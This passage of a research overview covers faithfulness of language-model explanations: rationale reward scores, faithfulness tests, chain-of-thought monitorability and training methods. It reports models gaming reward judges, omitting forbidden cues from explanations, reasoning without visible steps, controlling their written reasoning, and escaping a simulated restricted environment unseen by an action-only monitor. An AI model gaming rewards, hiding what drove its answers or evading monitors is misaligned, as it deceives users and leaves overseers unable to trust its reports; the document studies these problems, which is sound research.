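| NumerSense | 46.23 → 55.28 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 67.44% |
| QASC | 58.64 → 60.15 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 66.6% |

Accuracy and plausibility rose on every dataset, but consistency improved little. On StrategyQA, the trained model's rationale raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of only four percentage points. Yet people preferred MARIO's rationales most often on this dataset, so their preferences must have depended largely on something other than the support for the answer that the consistency score measures.

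The comparison with a simpler method also suggests that people notice much that the scores don't measure. Ramnath and colleagues trained another model by repeatedly keeping outputs with correct answers, as in STaR. On OpenBookQA, it matched Classic MARIO almost exactly on every score, with 65.86% accuracy and a consistency of 0.08. But people preferred MARIO's rationale for 69.65% of the questions and the other model's for 22.88%.

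Because the consistency score uses the correct answer, it can also penalize honest rationales. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and a reader model gives it a probability of 0.6 before seeing the rationale. The model being trained answers "no" because of a false belief, and its rationale states that belief. If reading the rationale lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.3, the rationale scores −0.3, even though it accurately reports why the model was wrong. A rationale that argued for "yes" would score well even if the model then answered "no".

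Ramnath and colleagues chose this because a rationale for a wrong answer can mislead readers. Their model also writes its rationale before its answer, so a better rationale should lead to a better answer. The choice makes sense when the aim is useful text rather than an accurate account of the model's reasons.

### How models game quality scores

VERA scores rationales for common sense, but StrategyQA questions often require historical or other specific facts, so Ramnath and colleagues tried adding a factuality score. A dedicated fact-checking system was too slow. Instead, they prompted a larger language model to say whether each rationale was factually correct and used its probability of "yes" as the reward.

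The model learned to repeat itself. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. Repeating a true sentence is an easy way to write more without risking a mistake. When the researchers added diversity to the reward, the model stopped repeating itself but wrote incomplete rationales. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it explained only that hypothermia is a condition in which the body can't produce enough heat. It left out the temperature on Venus, which the question depends on.

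Both rationales scored well on the measures used in training. They would probably have scored poorly on answer consistency, since neither helps much to answer the question, but these experiments did not include that score. There was also no reliable automatic score for completeness, because existing ones needed human-written rationales for comparison.

Blocking one way to exploit the reward can lead a model to find another, even when a language model judges the whole response. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to write realistic conversational replies, using scores from a three-billion-parameter judge as the reward. The model wrote very long replies, repeated earlier turns and offered several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of this but led to new tricks. The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which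 was too expensive to use in training.

### When the reward favours hiding a cue

Readers can easily spot repetition, but it is harder for them to notice when a convincing explanation hides the real reason for an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that people often find a model's explanations persuasive even when its answers are wrong.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studies how this affects preference training, which makes a model more likely to give responses that people would prefer. The responses are usually scored by a reward model instead of people, and it scores only their text.

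The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a cue, meaning something in the input that could sway its answer, and told it not to use the cue. In the Math Book test, the input included the solution to the mathematics problem the model had to solve. In the BiasQA test, the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. To check whether the model used the cue, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one and the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

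The model used the forbidden solution even before preference training. Access to the solution raised its accuracy by 18.1 points, but it admitted using the solution only 1.6 points more often. The reward model gave high scores to correct answers but lower ones when the model admitted breaking the rule, which created an incentive to leave the admission out.

Ferreira and colleagues first left the model unchanged and used the reward model to choose the best of 16 responses. On Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy also rose in the comparison without the solution, and the gap between the two conditions narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the higher accuracy alone does not show more copying. The evidence from BiasQA is clearer, because the gap in stereotypical answers widened from 7.6 to 20.9 points while admissions rose only from 23.3%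 to 30.3%.

They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The reward model scored ten responses to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer favoured by the cue without mentioning the cue, but gave a different answer when the cue was absent.

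Their remedy gives the reward model evidence of which inputs mattered. Before scoring, the trainer runs the question again without the cue. If the answer changes, the trainer adds a sentence to the original response admitting that the model used the cue. A stricter version adds the sentence only when the change is away from the answer that the cue favoured. With the larger of two reward models, the shares of unfaithful explanations were:

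| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Admission added after any change of answer | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Admission added under the stricter rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The remedy roughly halved unfaithful explanations on BiasQA but made little difference on Math Book, perhaps because the reward model still gave high scores to correct answers. The harm also depends on the reward model. With the smaller reward model, ordinary DPO produced 25.7% unfaithful explanations on Math Book and 13.2% on BiasQA, close to the rates without training.

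The remedy removes the advantage of hiding a cue but doesn't reward honesty. The trainer adds the same sentence whether or not the explanation already mentioned the cue, so the model mainly learns to avoid using the cue. The trainer also has to know in advance which cue to remove.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared pairs of responses with the same answer, where one admitted the influence of a cue and the other, unfaithful one didn't. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, preferred the unfaithful response for 63% of the pairs from one reasoning model and 71% from another. The preference remained strong even for cues that came without an instruction to ignore them. The unfaithful response was also the shorter one in 69–82% of cases, so a reward for brevity could have the same effect.

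### Language models as the reward

Current methods often combine scores from a language-model judge with a check of the final answer. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 31-billion-parameter judge scores the reasoning on validity, clarity, checking its own answer and avoiding dead ends, and the average of the four scores is the reward for reasoning quality. A separate model trained for brevity earns a high reward only if its answer is correct, which stops it from gaining by giving short wrong answers.

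*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias may favour long responses, flattery or claims of being correct. Reward gaming raises the bias but not the true quality. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. A judge that was too generous would overrate all responses by the same amount, so generosity alone could not explain its scores rising while the stronger judge's scores fell.

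Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and the reward depended on which criteria a judge marked as met. As a seven-billion-parameter model trained, they counted how many of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

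With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. On a separate medical test, the model's performance peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the training reward kept rising. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase.

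Some of the judges' mistakes are especially relevant to scoring explanations. In 16.6% of the wrongly credited cases, the response made the main claim but lacked a required element such as a reason or a qualification. In another 17.9%, the judge inferred a claim that the response did not make. Training on such a judge's scores would reward a model for explanations with missing steps.

A stronger judge can't make up for a rubric that omits important faults. After training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on what a response should contain, and only 8.6% was on checking that claims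 were true or that faults were absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical consultations, where training raised coverage by 5 points and reduced appropriateness by 28.

Models can also exploit the judge in cruder ways. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports high scores for responses that merely claim to be correct, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes judges that rewarded empty phrases like those that open a chain of reasoning. Requiring the judge to quote supporting text, as *OPD Before RL* does when it regrades responses, reduces the reward for unsupported claims.

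Quality scores also need to be paired with a check on the answer, even when the explanation is the main concern. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), adding a reward for the rationale improved models trained to judge other models' responses. But without a reward for the final verdict, a model could reason well and then give a verdict that contradicted its reasoning.

High scores from reward models are also a poor guide to whether others can use the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (about −0.28) between these scores and how much the reasoning helped weaker models, and the correlation nearly disappeared once they accounted for accuracy.

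Judges also can't reliably tell which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated each step's importance by how much including it changed the model's success rate over many attempts. Capable judges identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best performance possible given the noise in the estimates. A reward based on such judgements can favour steps that look important over those that made a difference. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah (2026) instead bases the reward on tests of what influences the model's own answers.

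## How is it tested whether an explanation is faithful to the model?

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because they can't look up the true reasons for a model's answer. They change the input or the written reasoning, run the model again, and check whether the effect on the answer matches what the explanation implies.

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) distinguish two properties that faithfulness tests can measure. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer. It has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the written reasoning. Only an explanation written before the answer can have causal faithfulness, but one written afterwards can still have explanatory faithfulness.

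Reasoning can also affect the answer while leaving out the real cause. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) is 3 or 6 and suggests that it is 3. The model writes "3! = 3" and picks 3. Its answer may well depend on that line, but the line doesn't mention the user's suggestion, which misled the model.

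### Inserting words and cues

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a widely used test of explanatory faithfulness. It has three steps:

1. An editor model proposes words to insert into the input, aiming for a different answer. It tries four positions, with four candidates for each.
2. The model under test answers and explains each changed input.
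3. If the answer changes and the explanation mentions none of the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second describes "a tall person in a suit". The model labeled the pair neutral, with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the editor made the suit in the second sentence blue, the model switched to "contradiction" and gave the explanation "A man is not a tall person." The word "blue" had changed the answer, but the explanation didn't mention it.

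Atanasova and colleagues tested four kinds of T5 model and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. On CoS-E, the insertions changed the least faithful model's answer for 67% of the questions. In 88% of those cases the explanation didn't mention the insertion, so the test found an unfaithful explanation for 59% of all questions. The highest figures on the other datasets were 52% for ComVE and 37% for e-SNLI. A question counts if just one of up to 32 attempts finds an unfaithful explanation, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful, and a longer search would probably find more failures.

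An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is rare, and argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway, because inserting it changed the answer.

Another test in the same study turned the explanation into a new input. One model judged that people talking outside a building were not necessarily having a chat, and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, and it judged that the first sentence entailed the second, contradicting its explanation. This test showed 23–40% of explanations to be unfaithful on ComVE and 8–10% on e-SNLI, where the method could convert fewer than half of the explanations into new inputs.

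A user's opinion is a more realistic influence on a model's answer than a random adjective. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose test Parcalabescu and Frank describe, added cues such as a suggested answer or example questions whose correct answer was always A. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the cue changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this test with three models of three to eight billion parameters. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, or black squares marking one of the options. It always pointed to an option that the model had not chosen without the cue. When the model switched to that option, its rationale left out the cue at least 80% of the time for every model, dataset and type of cue. It almost never mentioned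 metadata or black squares. These rates are a poor guide to larger reasoning models, since Zaman and Srivastava cite earlier work in which models trained to reason at length mentioned cues more often.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these omissions make a rationale incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text must leave out some of what influenced the answer. If so, the model should mention the cue in some of its other rationales for the same question. They drew 128 rationales per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k rationales would mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion and k was 16, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. When the cue was metadata or black squares, drawing more rationales made little difference.

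The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its rationales has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and most users read only one. The result does show that the model can sometimes report the professor's influence. There is no such evidence for metadata and black squares, possibly because, as Parcalabescu and Frank suggest, a model may not recognize that the cue influenced it and so could hardly report it. But an explanation that omits the cue is equally uninformative to a reader who wants to know what caused the answer, whether or not the model could have reported it.

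### Why counting mentions is not enough

The simplest score for an insertion test is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, but a useful explanation must also leave out the parts that didn't affect the answer.

Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) in 2024. It uses random adjectives and adverbs, most of which have little effect, and measures each one's influence by how far it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers:

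influence = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|

The sum covers all the possible answers. With two answers, the influence is 0.02 if the probability of one shifts from 49% to 51%, and 0.48 if it shifts from 1% to 49%. A test that only checks whether the top answer changed would count the first shift but not the second.

The CCT score is the correlation between how much an inserted word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions that word. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that mentions are unrelated to influence. For example, inserting "joyous" into a sentence about horses shifted the model's probabilities by 0.7 when the question was whether the horses were scrawny. The model's explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The score rises when explanations mention influential words like this one and falls when they mention unimportant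 ones.

The two scores can rank explanations very differently. Siegel and colleagues got these results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them:

| Dataset | Influential insertions not mentioned | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations mention important words most often, which makes them look the most faithful. But they mention unimportant words almost as often, because they tend to be long and repeat much of the question.

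Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified the CCT. Their version, the phi-CCT, records only whether the insertion changed the answer, so it also works when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. Let a be the number of influential insertions that the explanations mention and b the number they leave out. Let c and d be the same two numbers for uninfluential insertions. Then

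phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

If the explanations mention 40 of 50 influential insertions and 10 of 50 uninfluential ones, phi is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6. If they instead mentioned 49 of 50 in both groups, they would include 98% of the influential insertions rather than 80%, but phi would fall to 0.

Across 75 models, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while counting mentions accounted for only 9%. Both correlations have a weakness, however. Random words rarely change a model's answer, and when influential words are rare, the scores favour very short explanations. On ComVE, for instance, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of the model Qwen 2.5 72B. The table shows how this affects two styles of explanation:

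| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Phi if half the words are influential | Phi if 1.4% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Brief | 40% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The brief style does better in the last column even though it leaves out most of the words that mattered. This is because 20% of the many unimportant words is far more than 80% of the few important ones.

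To avoid this, the 2025 study also introduced F-AUROC. The researchers ask a model for explanations of different lengths, then plot the share of influential words the explanations mention against the share of other words they mention. The score is the area under the curve. It ranges from 0.5 for explanations that give no information about influence to 1 for perfect ones, and it doesn't depend on how many words are influential. The detailed style would score 0.80 and the brief one 0.69, while a model that could write in both styles on request would score 0.83.

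Larger and more accurate models were more faithful on all these measures. Siegel and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the tasks were everyday common-sense questions. On those, an accurate model's true reasons also sound good, so there is no incentive to hide them. Insertion tests also cover only adjectives and adverbs. They check whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, not whether the explanation uses it sensibly, so a model trained on such a score could learn to list adjectives.

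### Damaging the written reasoning

Tests of causal faithfulness leave the question alone and change the rationale. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes four ways to do this, which Anthropic's researchers tried on a 175-billion-parameter model:

- **Cutting.** They stop the rationale after each sentence and make the model answer, much as Yu and colleagues later did.
- **Adding a mistake.** They replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there.
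- **Filler.** They replace the rationale with rows of dots, to see whether extra tokens help the model even when they have no content.
- **Rewording.** They paraphrase the rationale, in case its exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss.

In one question from the study, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the rationale, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. It followed the altered rationale even though the question still gave 24%.

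For cuts and mistakes, the researchers plotted how often the model kept its original answer against the point at which they intervened. The score is the area above that curve. If the model keeps its answer 60% of the time on average, the score is about 0.4, and if it always keeps it, the score is 0. Results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
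|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 0.8 |

The model's answers can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely helps, as on LogiQA. Filler text did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so for this model the benefit seemed to come from the content of the reasoning.

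A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. On ARC Easy, the model could answer 96% of the questions without any reasoning, so damaging the rationale could change few answers. The rationale may still describe correctly how the model gets its answers. Parcalabescu and Frank make the related objection that, where reasoning adds little accuracy, the test can't distinguish a model that doesn't use its rationale from one that relies on the question. A model that corrects an inserted mistake would also look unfaithful, although most users would want it to do that.

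This ambiguity complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. In the Anthropic study, dependence on reasoning rose up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, which suggested that the most capable models give the least faithful explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this trend came from a single family of models. Larger models can also answer more questions without reasoning, so the fall may partly reflect their greater ability. This would explain why larger models can look worse on damage tests, where they need the written steps less, but better on insertion tests, where they are more likely to mention the words that mattered.

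Researchers still use damage tests, which replace or remove the rationale and check whether the answer changes. *CASE* (2026), for example, reports the share of 500 answers that change when dots replace the rationale. Zaman and Srivastava applied the same kind of test to rationales that had failed to mention a cue. Removing the rationale changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one.

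Another method changes the model instead of the text. It trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the model still gives the same answer without writing a rationale. If the answer changes, the model probably used the knowledge in that step to answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the rationales suitable for this test contained such a step.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning the cue. They give good evidence of causal faithfulness, since these rationales often affected the answer and sometimes passed on part of the cue's influence. The concern about explanatory faithfulness remains, because the line "3! = 3" would also pass on the influence of the user's suggestion, but a reader would not learn from it that the suggestion was the cause.

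### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation states the model's real criteria, it should help someone predict how the model will answer similar questions. Counterfactual simulatability, which Chen and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, tests this. LAS instead tests whether a simulator can predict the answer being explained.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made two changes to the earlier method. They first measured how well the simulator predicts without the explanation, because many answers are easy to guess. They then expressed the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

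normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, meaning they remove 30% of its errors on balance. A rise from 0.60 to 0.66 is just as large in absolute terms but gives a gain of only 0.15. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations lower accuracy. The score becomes unstable when accuracy without explanations is close to 1, because the denominator is tiny.

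The test depends heavily on which related questions are chosen. In an example from the 2024 work, a model outputs the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. A simulator then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends mainly on what the model has learned about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't cover. Inserting random words avoids this problem but often produces unnatural sentences.

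Mayne and colleagues instead used pairs of real cases that differed in at most two features. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For example, a model might judge a patient's risk of heart disease and explain its answer, and the simulator would then predict the model's answer for a similar patient of a different age. The study covered 7,000 pairs and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as simulators.

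Explanations improved prediction accuracy for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalized gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. Larger models did better in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Explanations by other models also helped, so the size of the gain does not by itself measure a model's self-knowledge.

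Part of the remaining error comes from models that answer the same question differently on different attempts. For Qwen3-32B, a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach a gain of 78%, compared with 36% using the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the shortfall.

In about 5–15% of cases, the explanation misled every simulator. The rate was highest for the smallest models and 6–9% for the commercial ones. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. This plausible principle can't be the whole reason, because it implies staying on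 course both times.

In the wider results for income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. These results don't support reading the previous example as a sign that models mainly hide social bias. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features.

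### Consistency, prediction and the inner process

Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests of this kind examine only what a model writes, not the process that produced it. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together when its input changes. A faithful model should be consistent, but consistency doesn't establish faithfulness, because a model could compute its answers and its explanations separately. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely. Some disagreement is expected because insertion and damage tests measure different properties, but passing one test is not enough to call a model faithful.

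Claude's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 illustrates the objection. Claude says it carries the 1, but it uses a different method. A simulator relying on this explanation would still correctly predict Claude's answers to similar sums, because both methods give the right result. If someone changed a digit, the answer would change and the explanation would probably mention the new digit. The explanation could therefore do well on both prediction and insertion tests while describing the wrong computation.

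Parcalabescu and Frank tried to get closer to the model's inner process with a measure called CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The score is low if the answer depends mainly on one word and the explanation on another. To find one token's contribution, the method hides different combinations of the other tokens and averages how much the token changes the probability of the output. An input of 20 tokens has over a million combinations, so the method samples 41 of them.

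"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" doesn't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness either, since the same tokens can contribute to the answer and the explanation in different ways. When Claude adds 36 and 59 and explains how it did so, for example, the digits would matter for both the sum and the explanation.

Barez and colleagues (2025) take the sceptical position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They accept, according to Zaman and Srivastava's summary, that written reasoning is useful for communication and for spotting unwanted behaviour, but they consider it insufficient by itself and want researchers to check it against causal evidence from inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava agree that such checks are valuable but disagree about how much an explanation's failure to mention a cue proves.

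Mayne and colleagues instead call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They regard this as the main way explanations benefit users. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is faithful by this definition, at least for ordinary sums, but not by Jacovi and Goldberg's, because it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

Which definition is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. A doctor who wants to know how a model would judge the next patient can use an explanation that predicts this, even if the model reaches its answer differently from how the explanation describes. Prediction is weaker evidence for someone worried about rare cases, because two methods that agree on ordinary inputs may give different answers on unusual ones. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average and may not be enough where safety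 depends on the worst case. Their models also had no clear incentive to hide their reasons.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, proposes measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness for most practical purposes. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. A rationale could misdescribe most of a computation and still reveal that the model plans to cheat on a test. According to the paper's abstract, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

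### Evidence from the newest models

Cue tests become less informative as models improve, because capable models are less easily swayed. A cue that rarely changes the answer leaves few cases in which to check whether the explanation mentions it. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no workable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

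Recent studies of the leading models have concentrated on whether they can solve problems without writing out the steps and whether they can control what their written reasoning contains. Either ability could make written reasoning less revealing. A model that must write out its steps to solve a problem has to include at least some of its real work in the text. A model with either ability may still explain a given answer faithfully, but there is less reason to trust its explanation.

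*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected. AISI, which tests models before their release, published the paper on December 2, 2026. According to AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this matters for oversight because developers often use one model to monitor another by reading both its actions and its reasoning.

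凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. When a model can solve a problem this way, damaging the rationale may no longer change the answer, and the model could write almost any plausible derivation beside a correct result. Anthropic's 2023 finding that reasoning helped through its visible content may not hold for such models.

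Models also appear to have gained control over their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of control as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

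Some of the causes are part of ordinary training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without written steps to better text prediction in the base model and to some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, both common ways of teaching models to explain their answers, can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

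Watching a model's actions cannot fully replace reading its reasoning. In another AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor saw only their actions. In the environment with the weakest protections, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. The test used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

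## How can a model be trained to give faithful explanations?

A trainer can use one answer key to grade every model's answer to a mathematics problem, but not its explanation, because a faithful explanation depends on how that model reached its answer. Suppose two models both answer "have fun" to the hamburger question. The first chooses it because of the word "friends", while the second picks the most cheerful option whatever the question. An explanation that mentions friends would be true only of the first model, and it could stop being true of that model if further training changed how it answers.

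Cheah points out that a trainer therefore can't collect example explanations once and reuse them for every model. Instead, the trainer can test what influences a particular model's answers and then train that model on the results.

### Explanations built from influential words

Supervised fine-tuning needs example explanations, so the trainer has to construct some that are likely to be faithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this for Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model judged whether tweets were positive or negative, sorted news headlines into four topics, and did natural language inference. For each input, the researchers replaced one word at a time with the marker "REDACTED" and measured how far the probability of the model's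 answer fell:

influence of a word = p(answer | whole input) − p(answer | input with the word redacted)

They then built an explanation around the most influential word. Suppose the model judges the tweet "I hate waking up early" to be negative, mainly because of the word "hate". The explanation could take one of three styles:

- **Attribution** names the word: "hate".
- **Redaction** repeats the tweet with the word blanked out: "I REDACTED waking up early."
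- **Counterfactual** replaces the word with one that should change the answer: "I love waking up early." The model itself proposes the new word.

Doi and colleagues trained a separate model for each style and task on about 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from Tulu's original training so that it would not forget other skills. To test a model, they had it answer and explain new inputs, edited each input as the explanation indicated, and ran the model again. An explanation counted as faithful if the answer changed. The table shows the share of faithful explanations before and after training for the larger model:

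| Style | Tweets | Inference | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

The score rose in 15 of 18 cases across both model sizes. Training on correct answers without explanations often made little difference or lowered the score, so the gains did not come simply from practice at the tasks.

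The percentages are low partly because many sentences contain no single word whose removal would change the answer. For the smaller model, even the constructed attributions for tweets passed the test only 34% of the time. Since these name the most influential word, other one-word attributions could hardly do better. Training raised the pass rate of the model's own attributions from 12% to 30%, close to that limit.

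The score can also rise without the model's explanations becoming more faithful. If the model becomes less certain of its answers, removing almost any word is more likely to change them. After attribution training on news, the larger model's accuracy at sorting headlines fell from 81.5% to 59.7%, so some of its apparent gain in faithfulness may reflect less stable answers. This explanation is less likely for tweets, where accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%.

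Some of the improvement carried over from one style of explanation to another. On tweets, the larger model trained only to name influential words also got better at blanking them out and at replacing them. The step from naming words to replacing them is sizeable, because the model must write a sentence that contradicts the answer instead of listing words that support it. However, some of the comparisons between styles rest on fewer than 50 usable explanations.

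Transfer to new tasks was weaker. Attribution training on tweets raised the score by 7.2 points on inference and 4.4 on news, but models trained in the other two styles did poorly on new tasks. Attribution was also the only style in which training on single words consistently improved explanations of two to five words.

Doi and colleagues checked whether the model had merely memorized a list of emotional words. Its faithful attributions were often words such as "hate" and "can't" on tweets, but words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" on news, so it had evidently learned more than a fixed list. However, the model could have produced the same pattern from a general sense of which words matter for a task, without any knowledge of its own behaviour.

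### Feedback instead of training

A model can also use a list of influential words as feedback on its explanation, without any training. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) had four models of seven or eight billion parameters answer a question, explain the answer, and then revise the explanation up to three times. In one version, the model criticized its own explanation before each revision. In others, it received a list of the five most important words in the input. The researchers got this list either by asking the model or by measuring how strongly each word contributed to the answer inside the model.

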